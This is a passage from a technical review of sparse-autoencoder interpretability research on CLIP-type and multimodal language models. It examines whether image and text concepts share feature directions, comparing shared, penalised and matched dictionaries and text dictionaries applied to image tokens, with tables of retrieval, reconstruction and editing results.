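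In CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP, another model of the CLIP type, pairs of features with higher correlations tended to have closer directions. But even among pairs with correlations of at least 0.8, the distances between their directions did not cluster near zero. The larger versions of all four models gave the same result.

These angles are evidence against the simpler explanation that Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest, in which the split comes from the sparsity rule's threshold and not from a difference in direction. If the threshold alone caused the split, a dictionary trained only on images and one trained only on text should find nearly the same direction for baseball.

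Some of the angle could still come from variation between dictionary training runs. Fel and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.54 between two dictionaries trained on the same image encoder with different seeds. Lee and colleagues do not report the natural control, which is to train two image dictionaries, match their features by correlation and measure the angles between them. The variation is probably smaller for common concepts, since the most energetic features in Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.92 between runs.

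The paired features may also differ in meaning. With a correlation of 0.67, one feature accounts for only 45% of the variance in the other. For example, the image feature might be active on any picture of a baseball field, while the text feature is active only on captions that mention a game. Two such features should have somewhat different directions even in a model that encodes each concept only once.

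### Why different directions produce different features

Lee and colleagues model a picture $x$ and its caption $y$ as sums over the same list of concepts, with the same strengths $z_i$ but possibly different directions:

$$x = \sum_i z_i \phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i \psi_i .$$

All directions have length 1, and each concept is absent from most inputs. The question is then which dictionary minimises the reconstruction error when the autoencoder may use one feature per input.

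If concepts are rare enough, most inputs that contain any concept contain exactly one, so the reconstruction error depends mainly on how well the dictionary reproduces each direction on its own. With $n$ concepts there are up to $2n$ directions, because each concept can have one direction in images and another in text. A dictionary with at least $2n$ features can give each direction its own feature and reproduce all of them exactly. Minimizing reconstruction error alone therefore splits any concept whose two directions differ into two features, however small the angle between them.

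With fewer than $2n$ features, some directions must share an entry. If two equally strong directions have a cosine of $\rho$, the best single entry lies halfway between them, and sharing it adds an error of $1-\rho$, in units of the mean squared activation. Suppose the direction for dog photographs has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction for the word "dog" and 0.8 with the direction for wolf photographs. Merging dog photographs with the word adds an error of 0.5, while merging them with wolf photographs adds 0.2. Because the error depends on the angle between directions and not on their meaning, a small dictionary would merge dogs with wolves before it merged pictures with words. Shrinking the dictionary may still reduce the split between images and text a little, as it did in Kaushik and colleagues' tests.

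Lee and colleagues checked this on artificial embeddings with 1,024 shared concepts, 512 found only in images and 512 only in text. They compared one dictionary of 8,192 features with two separate dictionaries of 4,096 each. When the image and text directions of a concept were close but not identical, the single dictionary often merged them and had larger errors than the separate dictionaries. The single dictionary did better when the directions were identical.

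The merging is surprising because 8,192 features are more than enough for every direction to have its own. The theory describes the best possible dictionary, which training evidently did not find. Lee and colleagues point out that autoencoders often have many features that never activate, so the number of usable features is smaller than the dictionary's nominal size.

### When a penalty merges two directions

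The group-sparse penalty of Kaushik and colleagues and the equal-energy penalty of Dhimoïla and colleagues both encourage a picture and its caption to activate the same features. Lee and colleagues studied the simplest case, a single concept, and worked out when such a penalty is strong enough to merge the concept's image and text directions.

If a concept's image and text directions have a cosine of 0.5, using a separate feature for each gives exact reconstruction, but the picture and caption have no active feature in common. A single shared feature halfway between the two directions has an inner product of $\sqrt{(1+0.5)/2} \approx 0.87$ with each. It reproduces three quarters of each embedding's squared length ($0.87^2 \approx 0.75$), so the reconstruction loss for each modality rises from zero to a quarter of the mean squared activation.

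The equal-energy penalty, in the simplified form that Lee and colleagues analyse, rewards the shared feature by the weight $\lambda$ times the product of the two activations, which is $0.75\lambda$. The two errors of 0.25 add up to 0.5, so merging lowers the total loss only if $0.75\lambda > 0.5$, or $\lambda > 0.67$. For any positive cosine $\rho$ the threshold is

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho} .$$

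The group-sparse penalty has two thresholds. Above the lower one, the features merge, and above the higher one, they stop activating, because the penalty also falls when activations shrink. The table gives all three thresholds for a concept that always has strength 1 when present.

| Cosine between the directions | Equal-energy: merge above | Group-sparse: merge above | Group-sparse: inactive above | Loss per modality after merging |
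|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 1.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.40 | 0.025 |

The group-sparse thresholds are proportional to the concept's strength. At a strength of 0.1, the weight of 0.05 that Kaushik and colleagues chose would merge directions with a cosine above about 0.64. The simplified equal-energy threshold does not depend on strength.

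Lee and colleagues observed the predicted trade-off on artificial data with a cosine of 0.5. Increasing the equal-energy penalty's weight made the codes of pictures and captions more alike but the learned directions less accurate. Increasing the group-sparse penalty's weight eventually reduced both the similarity of the codes and the accuracy of the directions.

### Matching two dictionaries after training

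If a concept has different directions in images and in text, one can learn each modality's directions separately and match them afterwards. Lee and colleagues train an image dictionary and a text dictionary independently, using only the reconstruction loss, then renumber the text features so that each has the same number as its best match among the image features.

Choosing partners one at a time can go wrong. Suppose image feature A has correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with text features 1 and 2, and image feature B has correlations of 0.7 and 0.1. Pairing A with 1 first, because 0.8 is the highest value, leaves B with 2 and a total of 0.9. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 1.4. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total:

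$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i c_{i,\pi(i)} ,$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the text feature assigned to image feature $i$. Renumbering leaves every direction unchanged, so it costs nothing in reconstruction. But it gives a partner to every feature that ever activates, including those with no real counterpart, such as an image feature for rounded photo edges. It also cannot pair one image feature for dogs with several text features for breeds.

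Lee and colleagues compared the methods on CLIP's smaller model, giving each method the same total number of parameters. They trained the methods on 2.8 million captioned web pictures and tested the codes with Kaushik and colleagues' ImageNet labelling test and a retrieval test. The retrieval test measures how often the code of a COCO photograph is closer to the code of its own caption than to that of any other caption (Recall@1).

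The matched dictionaries reached a Recall@1 of 16.0%, compared with 7.1% for a shared dictionary with the group-sparse penalty, 6.1% for a plain shared dictionary and 4.7% for one with the equal-energy penalty. Using captions to search for pictures gave the same order, with 11.4% for the matched dictionaries and 4.3% for the group-sparse penalty. On ImageNet, the group-sparse penalty scored slightly higher than the matched dictionaries, with 26.6% compared with 25.1%. Before matching, the separate dictionaries scored close to zero on every test, as expected, because their numbering is unrelated.

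The reconstruction errors fit the theory. On COCO, the error was 0.089 for the separate dictionaries, 0.090 for the plain shared dictionary, which can keep two directions for a concept by splitting it, and 0.105 for the shared dictionary with the group-sparse penalty. However, Lee and colleagues describe the group-sparse method only as a shared autoencoder with an added loss, without the random mask that improved Kaushik and colleagues' results.

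The advantage of matching also depends on the model and on how many features are allowed to be active. Each cell below gives image-to-text Recall@1, then ImageNet accuracy, both in percent.

| Model, active features | Plain shared | Group-sparse | Separate, then matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 16 | 3.0 / 12.6 | 5.1 / 20.3 | 13.3 / 22.9 |
| CLIP, 32 | 6.1 / 15.7 | 7.1 / 26.6 | 16.0 / 25.1 |
| CLIP, 64 | 9.8 / 15.0 | 11.8 / 33.0 | 11.2 / 19.3 |
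| CLIP large, 32 | 18.2 / 38.9 | 14.2 / 45.0 | 22.6 / 35.9 |
| OpenCLIP, 32 | 8.9 / 18.7 | 10.1 / 34.3 | 21.0 / 29.2 |
| OpenCLIP large, 32 | 26.5 / 50.9 | 23.7 / 53.9 | 27.4 / 42.4 |

For the large OpenCLIP model, matching barely improves retrieval over a plain shared dictionary and does clearly worse on ImageNet. It also does worse on ImageNet for the large CLIP model. But the angle between image and text features is similar in the large and small models, so the angle alone can't determine how badly a shared dictionary splits. Matching may do worse on ImageNet because many of its classes are animal species that seldom appear in captions, which leaves little data for estimating the correlations.

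Lee and colleagues used steering to test whether matched features also have corresponding effects. For each of COCO's 80 kinds of object, they found the text feature whose activation differed most between captions that mention the object and captions that don't. They added the direction of the matching image feature to the embeddings of 100 pictures without the object, then searched for the pictures nearest to the resulting embeddings. These pictures contained the object more reliably than those found using the shared dictionaries, with or without a penalty. A feature chosen entirely from captions can therefore be used to find an image direction with the same meaning, even though the two directions differ.

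### Why the equal-energy penalty made no difference

With the equal-energy penalty, Recall@1 was 4.7%, slightly below the plain shared dictionary's 6.1%, but it varied by about two points between runs. On this evidence, the penalty had little effect, which is hard to reconcile with the large changes Dhimoïla and colleagues reported for the same CLIP model.

The most likely reason is the weight, which Dhimoïla and colleagues set to about 0.0001. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, merging two directions with a cosine of 0.5 takes a weight of about 0.67. By their formula, a weight of 0.0001 would merge only directions with a cosine above 0.9999. The comparison is rough because the original method first rescales every code to length 1 and the analysis does not, but rescaling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than three orders of magnitude. Raising the weight to 0.67 isn't an option, because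 features that are active on every input appeared at weights above 0.001.

The two teams also used different autoencoders. Dhimoïla and colleagues added the penalty to matching pursuit, which produced an unusually split dictionary on CLIP without it. Lee and colleagues added it to a TopK autoencoder, whose dictionary was probably less split to begin with.

A reward with such a small weight can only affect the choice between dictionaries that reconstruct the embeddings almost equally well. In the earlier example, where a picture is $s + g$ and its caption is $s + h$, the split and shared dictionaries both reconstruct perfectly, so even a weak reward for agreement could select the shared one. If every concept in CLIP had two directions 60 degrees apart, merging them would increase the reconstruction error by far more than the reward. Dhimoïla and colleagues' success with matching pursuit therefore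 suggests that CLIP has at least some directions that images and text share. Their tests on artificial data also support this.

### Whether the angle is only an offset

In the same example, the two features of the split dictionary are 60 degrees apart, even though $s$, the part that represents the dog, is identical in both. If $g$ and $h$ are constant offsets, the angle comes entirely from the modality gap, not from any difference in how the model encodes dogs.

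Lee and colleagues' theory can't distinguish a constant offset between image and text embeddings from a difference in concept directions. They prove that a modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept, because in their model each picture would have exactly the same embedding as its caption if every concept had the same direction in both modalities. But the model has no term for a constant offset, so any offset counts as a difference in concept directions.

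Their experiments are less exposed to this problem because the trained autoencoders include a learned offset. Each dictionary could store its own modality's average there, leaving only $s$ for the feature, but nothing guarantees this. If the leftover offsets for images and text were at right angles to each other and to $s$, each would have to make up 42% of its direction's squared length to produce the baseball pair's cosine of 0.58. That is a large share, so a constant offset probably isn't the whole explanation.

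A direct test would be to subtract each modality's average embedding before training the two dictionaries, then measure the angles again. Lee and colleagues report no such test. Dhimoïla and colleagues still found differences between pictures and captions after centring, but these don't settle the question, because features that only one modality uses could explain them.

Experiments on artificial data suggest that the modality gap can split a dictionary into image-only and text-only features even when the concept directions agree. In Lee and colleagues' data, a shared dictionary worked well once each concept had one direction. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' data, a standard autoencoder still learned spurious single-modality features under nearly the same condition. Dhimoïla and colleagues imitated the modality gap by including one strong image-only or text-only component in every input, which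 Lee and colleagues did not do. The two studies also used different autoencoders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

If a real angle remains after centring, contrastive training might explain it. Each concept that a picture and caption share adds to their similarity, so training would align the directions of common concepts more strongly than those of rare ones. Lee and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not test it. If it is right, common concepts should have smaller angles between their image and text directions, which seems at odds with Papadimitriou and colleagues' finding that the most heavily used features are nearly all single-modality.

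### One code with two decoders

Another design avoids the conflict during training by using one list of features for both modalities but giving each feature two directions, one for rebuilding images and one for rebuilding text. A universal sparse autoencoder does much the same for separate models. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.5, an encoder row halfway between them gives an activation of 0.87 for either input. A single decoder would lose a quarter of the squared length, but two decoders can rebuild both inputs exactly, because each can multiply 0.87 by 1.15 times its own direction.

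Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VL-SAE*, built such an autoencoder for OpenCLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. They argue that a single decoder forces the code to record whether the input was a picture or a text, since the decoder has no other way to know which kind of embedding to rebuild. Their encoder is also unusual. It rescales the embedding $x$ and each row $w_i$ to length 1 and computes the activation from the distance between them:

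$$z_i = 2 - \lVert x - w_i \rVert ,$$

after which TopK keeps the largest values. By the triangle inequality, the activations of a picture $x$ and a caption $y$ on any feature, before TopK, can differ by at most $\lVert x - y \rVert$. Similar embeddings must therefore have similar activations.

For CLIP-type models this guarantee is weak. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of CLIP's image and text embeddings, so matching pairs must be at least that far apart on average, while activations range only from 0 to 2. Because the distance falls whenever the cosine rises, TopK selects the same features from either measure once the encoder's rows are fixed. Using distances does change the strength of the activations and how training proceeds.

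In practice, the distance-based encoder and separate decoders both helped. The researchers used CLIP to compare each feature's top images with its own top texts and with those of other features. For the largest OpenCLIP model they tested, a standard shared autoencoder scored 0.189 for the same feature and 0.169 for different ones, a difference of 0.020. The distance-based encoder raised the difference to 0.066, and adding separate decoders raised it to 0.099. For LLaVA, the two changes together raised it only from 0.018 to 0.043.

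Separate decoders for images and text make it easier for the two to share a feature, but don't ensure that the feature means the same thing in both. VL-SAE's main loss contains only reconstruction errors, so one feature could represent dogs in images and cars in text without increasing the loss. The only safeguard is that both inputs must lie close to the same encoder row. The comparison also includes separate image and text dictionaries whose features were not matched, so they are bound to disagree. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that matched dictionaries would have been a much stronger baseline.

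Using the shared code slightly improved the models. Adding the similarity of the sparse codes to OpenCLIP's usual similarity, with a weight chosen separately for each task, raised average accuracy over 14 labelling tasks by 0.6 to 0.9 points. In LLaVA-1.5, the researchers used the code to bring text activations closer to image activations while the model answered questions about which objects were present. Accuracy on the hardest version of the test rose from 78.7% to 83.6%.

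For LLaVA and Qwen-VL, however, an additional autoencoder first maps the model's activations into a new space, where contrastive training pulls matching images and texts together. The dictionary decomposes these mapped activations instead of the model's own. Without this extra step, most of the design's measured advantage disappeared. The agreement between image and text codes therefore comes partly from the extra training, and is weak evidence that LLaVA itself uses one feature for both.

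The same caution applies to *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which uses a shared sparse code to connect two frozen models that had never been trained together, the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model Vicuna. A nonlinear network adapts the visual features to language. One sparse encoder processes the original visual features, the adapted ones and the text features, and each kind has its own decoder. Added losses make the adapted visual code similar to the code of the matching caption, and make features with the same index in both codes rise and fall together across image-caption pairs. The reconstructed visual vectors then go into Vicuna as image tokens.

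SAVERA scored 0.562 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match human-written ones, compared with 0.511 for the best of the other connectors trained on the same data. Without the shared sparse encoder, the score fell to 0.538, and the share of captions mentioning an absent object rose from 9.1% to 12.2%. Removing the module that lets Vicuna access the original visual features again had a larger effect, lowering CIDEr to 0.501 and raising that share to 13.7%.

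That module matters because adapting the visual features to language loses information. Scores on tests of spatial relations fell from 76.1% with the original features to 65.5% with the adapted ones, and object recognition scores fell from 66.6% to 59.8%. The loss resembles the one caused by merging two directions, but it arises in a nonlinear network rather than in a shared dictionary entry.

SAVERA also offers evidence on whether one simple transformation relates image directions to text directions. In versions without the extra module, replacing the nonlinear adaptation with a geometric mapping lowered CIDEr from 0.501 to 0.397, and replacing it with a linear map lowered it to 0.322. A linear map can represent any rotation, so its lower score suggests that the ranking reflects how well each version trained as well as what it could express. The scores alone therefore don't show that image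 and text concepts differ by more than a rotation.

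## Reading image tokens with dictionaries trained on text

When a dictionary's training loss encourages a picture and its caption to activate the same features, some of the agreement may come from the loss. A dictionary trained only on text avoids this problem because nothing in its training could have tied its dog feature to photographs of dogs. If that feature is still active on the image tokens of a dog photograph inside a multimodal language model, the model most likely represents the picture along a direction it also uses for the word "dog".

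A dictionary trained on text represents any vector using text features, even when they fit badly, so every picture will activate some of them. The evidence that images and text share concepts therefore depends on whether the active features match what is in the picture, how often they match, and how much of the image token they account for.

### Examples from Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model that accepts text and images. They trained the dictionaries only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

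One feature in the largest dictionary is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. To test whether it is also active on images, the researchers gave Claude a photograph of the bridge. Some features were strongly active on many images regardless of content, so the researchers discarded every feature that was also active on a photograph of the singer Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active of those that remained, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

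Some of the more abstract features also responded to images. A feature for security flaws in code was active on pictures of people bypassing physical security. A feature for backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) was active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These pictures look nothing like code, so the features seem to represent ideas that code and pictures share.

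The image results are examples that Templeton and colleagues picked by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. For text, by contrast, they had another model grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features, and the strong activations fitted the features' descriptions well. The paper doesn't report how often the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on images of other bridges, what share of the text features work on images, or how well the dictionary reconstructs an image token. The need for the Taylor Swift filter suggests that part of an image's sparse code has little to do with what the picture shows.

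### Base-model features in LLaVA

In an exploratory post, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues used a version of LLaVA built on the language model Gemma 2B, with dictionaries that another researcher had trained on the original Gemma. They ran 100 pictures from each class of CIFAR-100 through the model and removed features that occurred more than 1,000 times in total. The table shows the most common remaining feature for each of three classes and the number of pictures in which it appeared.

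| Pictures | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | A book title, *The Blue Zones* (25) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) |
| Skyscrapers | Property listings and office space (11) | Magnification and inspection (32) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
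| Clouds | Possessive pronouns (4) | Weather conditions (24) | Aerial activities (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The features at layer 0 have almost nothing to do with the pictures, while most of those at layers 10 and 12 are at least related to them. The second most common feature for clouds at layer 12, active on 89 of the 100 pictures, had the description "cloud computing and infrastructure". The model may connect pictures of clouds to the word "cloud" in all its senses, or the feature may stand for the word in general and its description may be too narrow. A dictionary trained on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma had a feature for the word "cloud" in various contexts that was active on 80 of the pictures.

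Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the sparse codes of the image tokens, and it recognised the classes nearly as well as LLaVA's image encoder. This is weaker evidence than the descriptions, because the classifier learns during training which class each feature indicates. It could learn to recognise dolphins even if they always activated the feature for cooking recipes.

### Measuring the fit layer by layer

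LLaVA's training on images also changes the weights of its language model, so features from the original model may no longer mean quite the same thing. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They froze CLIP's image encoder and Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, and trained only the projector, a single linear map connecting the two. The resulting model worked but was weak. It answered 39.6% of questions correctly on GQA, a test about objects and their relations in photographs, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

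Because Gemma's weights had not changed, they could use Gemma Scope, a public collection of text dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2. They compared image tokens with text tokens using three measures. The first two are the reconstruction error and the fraction of the dictionary that is active:

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert a_i - \hat a_i \rVert^2, \qquad S_\ell = \frac{1}{cN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_i \rVert_0 .$$

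Here $a_i$ is the vector of image token $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\hat a_i$ its reconstruction, $z_i$ its sparse code, $N$ the number of image tokens and $c$ the number of features. $\lVert z_i \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. If image tokens are made of the same features as text, both numbers should be about as low for images as for text.

For the third measure, which tests meaning, Venhoff and colleagues removed features that were active on more than 5% of the images or 0.5% of the text data, then took the three strongest remaining features across all of a picture's image tokens. They gave the features' existing descriptions to GPT-4o, which judged whether any strongly matched something in the picture. For comparison, they wrote a text-only version of each example that stated the answer in words before asking the question.

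All three measures settled around layer 18 of Gemma's 26 layers. In earlier layers, the text dictionaries reconstructed image tokens poorly, despite using many features, and the strongest features seldom matched the picture. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens become fully expressed in language features only in the middle to late layers.

"Fully" is too strong, because one correct description out of three is enough for a match. A description such as "references to people" would fit a large share of photographs. Judging the same descriptions against the wrong pictures would show how much of the match rate is chance. The fit in late layers also has another possible explanation. A language model is trained to predict the next word at every position, and late layers prepare that prediction, so a dog feature in layer 20 may partly represent the word "dog" as a possible output, not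 only the content of the patch.

### What image tokens resemble at the input

If image tokens fit text features only in later layers, they might have no connection with words when they enter the language model. Fan, Tong and colleagues tested this without a dictionary in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026). They computed the cosine between an image token and the input embedding of every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, then listed the five nearest.

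Of the tokens inside the labelled box around an object, about 2% had the object's name among their five nearest vocabulary entries at the input, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. Five random entries from a vocabulary of tens of thousands would almost never include the right name, so some of the link to words exists from the start, but only in a few tokens.

This is compatible with a poor fit to text features in early layers, because the nearest word to an image token can still be far from it. A word with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the token, for example, accounts for only 1% of the token's squared length, whereas a dictionary has to reconstruct the whole vector.

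Fan and colleagues also found that about 40% of image tokens carry no information specific to the picture. When they removed the largest group of these tokens, about 30% of all tokens, LLaVA-1.5's average score over several tests rose from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. If the model with frozen Gemma has similar tokens, they count fully in $E_\ell$ and $S_\ell$ even though they contain little to interpret.

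Those two measures are harder to interpret because image tokens were much longer vectors than text tokens, and length alone can make a dictionary seem to fit badly. Suppose a feature becomes active above a threshold of 1, and a text token gives three features the values 1.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Only the first is active. An image token in the same direction but five times as long gives 7.5, 2.0 and 1.5, so all three are active. If the relative error is the same for both tokens, the squared error is 25 times as large for the image token. Dividing the squared error by the token's squared length would correct for this. Length affects the match between descriptions and pictures less, because that match depends on which features are strongest.

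Fan and colleagues think the projector learns to make image tokens long because training favours vectors that pass through the early layers almost unchanged and resemble text in the middle layers. To support this, they trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which image tokens skip the early layers. The average score was 53.3 when image tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the usual model. The early layers therefore seem to do little useful work on image tokens. However, the evidence that image tokens resemble middle-layer text concerns the lengths of the vectors more than their directions. Applying a middle-layer text dictionary to image tokens at the input would test the resemblance directly. If Fan and colleagues are right, it should fit better than the dictionary for the first layer.

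### A language model without the late fit

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements with more models. They connected each of three image encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, to two sizes of Gemma 2 and to Llama 3.1 8B, again training only a linear projector. I-JEPA learns without captions by predicting missing parts of a picture.

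With both Gemma models, image tokens again came to fit the text dictionaries in the later layers. With Llama they never did, as the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed high throughout the network. Descriptions of Llama's strongest features also rarely matched the images at any layer.

The late fit is therefore not a general property of multimodal language models, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Kravets and colleagues suggest that it is harder for a projector to map images into Llama's internal space. Their Llama models may also have learned to use images less effectively. With each of the three encoders, the Llama model scored slightly lower on GQA than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, despite having about four times as many parameters. The Llama dictionaries come from a different project, so their quality may differ too.

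### Training image tokens to fit the text dictionary

Kravets and colleagues then changed the projector's training so that image tokens would fit the text features from the start. Their method, VISTA, adds the text dictionaries' reconstruction error to the usual loss for predicting the right answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \lVert \hat a^{\ell} - a^{\ell} \rVert^2 ,$$

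where $a^\ell$ stands for the image tokens at layer $\ell$ and $M$ is a set of layers, usually the first five. The dictionaries, the language model and the image encoder all stay frozen. The projector can lower the added error only by producing image tokens that the text features can rebuild.

The added term doesn't reward the right meaning, since it would be just as low if every picture of a dog activated the features for cars. Even so, for DINOv2 with the smaller Gemma model, adding it made descriptions match the picture about three times as often, averaged over the layers. The match rate reached 63%, and it was still 58% on sketches, paintings, clip art and other images unlike the training photographs. Llama reached similar rates. The right meaning presumably comes from the question-answering loss, because a projector that mapped dogs to the features for cars would produce wrong answers.

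The dictionary fit those unfamiliar images about as well as it fit text. The reconstruction error was 6.49 for image tokens and 6.92 for text tokens. About 69 of the dictionary's 16,384 features (0.42%) were active per image token, and about 79 (0.48%) per text token. Since the loss doesn't measure error relative to the length of the token vectors, the projector could have achieved part of this improvement by making the image token vectors shorter.

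The effect on GQA accuracy depends on the model. With DINOv2, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.1% for the smaller Gemma and rose from 41.0% to 51.6% for Llama. With CLIP and the larger Gemma, it fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. A text dictionary has no feature for a visual property that people rarely write about, and VISTA's loss discourages the projector from passing such properties on. Finding these properties requires a dictionary trained on image tokens.

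VISTA shows that a linear map is enough to translate much of what DINOv2 encodes into features learned from text, even though DINOv2 was trained without captions. However, the results come from a model trained to fit the dictionary, so they don't show what an ordinary model does.

### Whether the features are in the right place

A cat feature should be active on the patches that show the cat. Kravets and colleagues tested this kind of match on 380 photographs from COCO. They took features whose descriptions matched an object in the photograph and checked whether the image token where each feature was most active was inside that object's bounding box.

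| Share of features in the right place | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

If the boxes covered a fifth of the picture on average, a random token would score 0.20, so two of CLIP's three scores may be close to chance. Kravets and colleagues attribute the low scores to CLIP's training, which rewards a good summary of the whole picture rather than accurate representations of its patches. This explanation fits the image-wide features and outlier tokens that Ro and colleagues found in CLIP. However, the score of 0.642 with the larger Gemma model shows that the language model also affects the result.

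Accurate positions make it possible to edit one object without changing the rest of the scene. In 100 photographs, Kravets and colleagues subtracted ten times the direction of the matching text feature from the image tokens inside an object's box to remove the object. To replace it, they added ten times the direction of another object's feature. A language model then judged the new description of the picture. A clean edit changes the object without adding anything that isn't in the photograph.

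| Edits out of 100 | Removal: clean | Removal: invented details | Removal: failed | Replacement: clean | Replacement: invented details | Replacement: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 47 | 49 | 4 | 59 | 28 | 13 |
| DINOv2 without the added loss | 10 | 2 | 88 | 3 | 0 | 97 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 18 | 4 | 78 | 7 | 4 | 89 |
| Pach and colleagues' CLIP dictionary, whole picture | 11 | 84 | 5 | 8 | 49 | 43 |
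| PatchSAE on CLIP, object's patches | 5 | 55 | 40 | 34 | 31 | 35 |

If a clean edit counts as 2 points and one with invented details as 1, VISTA with DINOv2 scores 35% higher than the best dictionary trained on images on removal, and 47% higher on replacement. On removal, both methods rarely fail, and at about the same rate, so the gain comes entirely from cleaner descriptions. The other dictionaries use CLIP instead of DINOv2, and VISTA did worse than both of them when it also used CLIP. Its advantage therefore depends on combining a text dictionary with DINOv2's accurate patches.

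The comparison between the first two rows is more informative about whether images and text share features. With the added loss, directions learned from text have the expected effect on image tokens, and without it they mostly have none. However, an edit of fixed size changes a long vector less than a short one, so if the added loss shortened the image tokens, some of the failures without it may have occurred because the edit was too weak.

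Some edits fail or have untidy results. When the direction for a cat was subtracted from an image of a cat on a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt sitting there. Subtracting a direction doesn't recover what was behind the cat, and the language model fills the gap with something plausible. Abstract features also worked in a few individual examples. Adding a feature for danger to the patches of a dog changed the model's answer about whether the dog was safe to approach.

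### Faces drawn in text

Text can also contain pictures. People draw faces with typed characters in ASCII art, and the SVG format describes a drawing as code that lists shapes with their positions and colours. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes features in models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are active both on such drawings and on ordinary prose about the same things. One is active on the word "eye" in several languages, on the @ signs that form the eyes of an ASCII face, and on the circles that form the eyes of an SVG face, even though the researchers had removed all comments and labels from the code.

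The feature's activation depends on what comes before. An @ sign alone does not activate it, but an @ sign below lines that establish the top of a head does. In SVG code, a small circle activates it only after a larger circle has established the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face in the code, the activation disappeared, because a language model reads in order and had not yet reached the face. Such features can also activate on the wrong shape, much as people see faces in clouds. When the researchers moved the code for a dog's mouth away from the code for its eyes, a mouth feature was most active on the dog's red collar.

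Some of these features also influence what the model draws. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5's base model for an SVG similar to a smiling face. Lowering a feature that promotes the word "smile" produced a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate strengths. Raising one that promotes "cat" added ears and whiskers. They had found these features with plain sentences about smiles and cats, so features identified from prose can control the shapes in a drawing. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary, and the evidence consists of selected examples.

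A text feature that responds to the eye in an SVG face shows a different kind of sharing from one that responds to a photograph. The SVG face reaches the model as text tokens, through the same word embeddings as any sentence, without an image encoder or projector. There is therefore no modality gap, and the dictionary's training text may have included similar drawings. The model still has to work out that certain coordinates or characters depict an eye. Goh and colleagues had found the reverse in CLIP, whose image encoder recognises written words in pictures. One test connecting the two kinds of sharing would be to render the SVG code as an image, give it to the same model, and check whether the same eye feature is active on the image tokens that cover the eye.

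## Dictionaries trained inside multimodal language models

Researchers who train a dictionary on a multimodal language model's activations apply the same reconstruction loss to image and text tokens, but the two kinds of token differ in ways that affect what the dictionary learns.

### Many image tokens, much repetition

Image tokens far outnumber text tokens. According to *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), they make up about 78% of a sequence in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and 93% in VizWiz, a set of photographs with questions about them. At 93%, the same improvement per token adds up to 13 times as much for image tokens as for text tokens, so training favours features that describe images.

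Many image tokens also repeat one another. A dog that covers 50 patches contributes 50 similar vectors, while a caption may contain the word "dog" only once. *UVU* (2026) describes a model that represents patches with entries from a fixed list of image tokens. Across 500 million patches, the most frequent entries mostly represented plain background. UVU's training compensates by sampling each entry in inverse proportion to its frequency, and someone training an autoencoder could choose patches in a similar way.

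Image and text tokens may also need different numbers of active features, as Joseph and colleagues' counts for CLIP and GPT-2 suggested. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for interpreting vision models, points out that a CLIP encoder with large patches divides a picture into only about 50 patches, so each patch has more to represent. The difference between image and text tokens may be smaller in a language model that receives hundreds of image tokens per picture. Even then, a TopK rule gives every patch the same number of active features, whether it shows empty sky or a crowded street.

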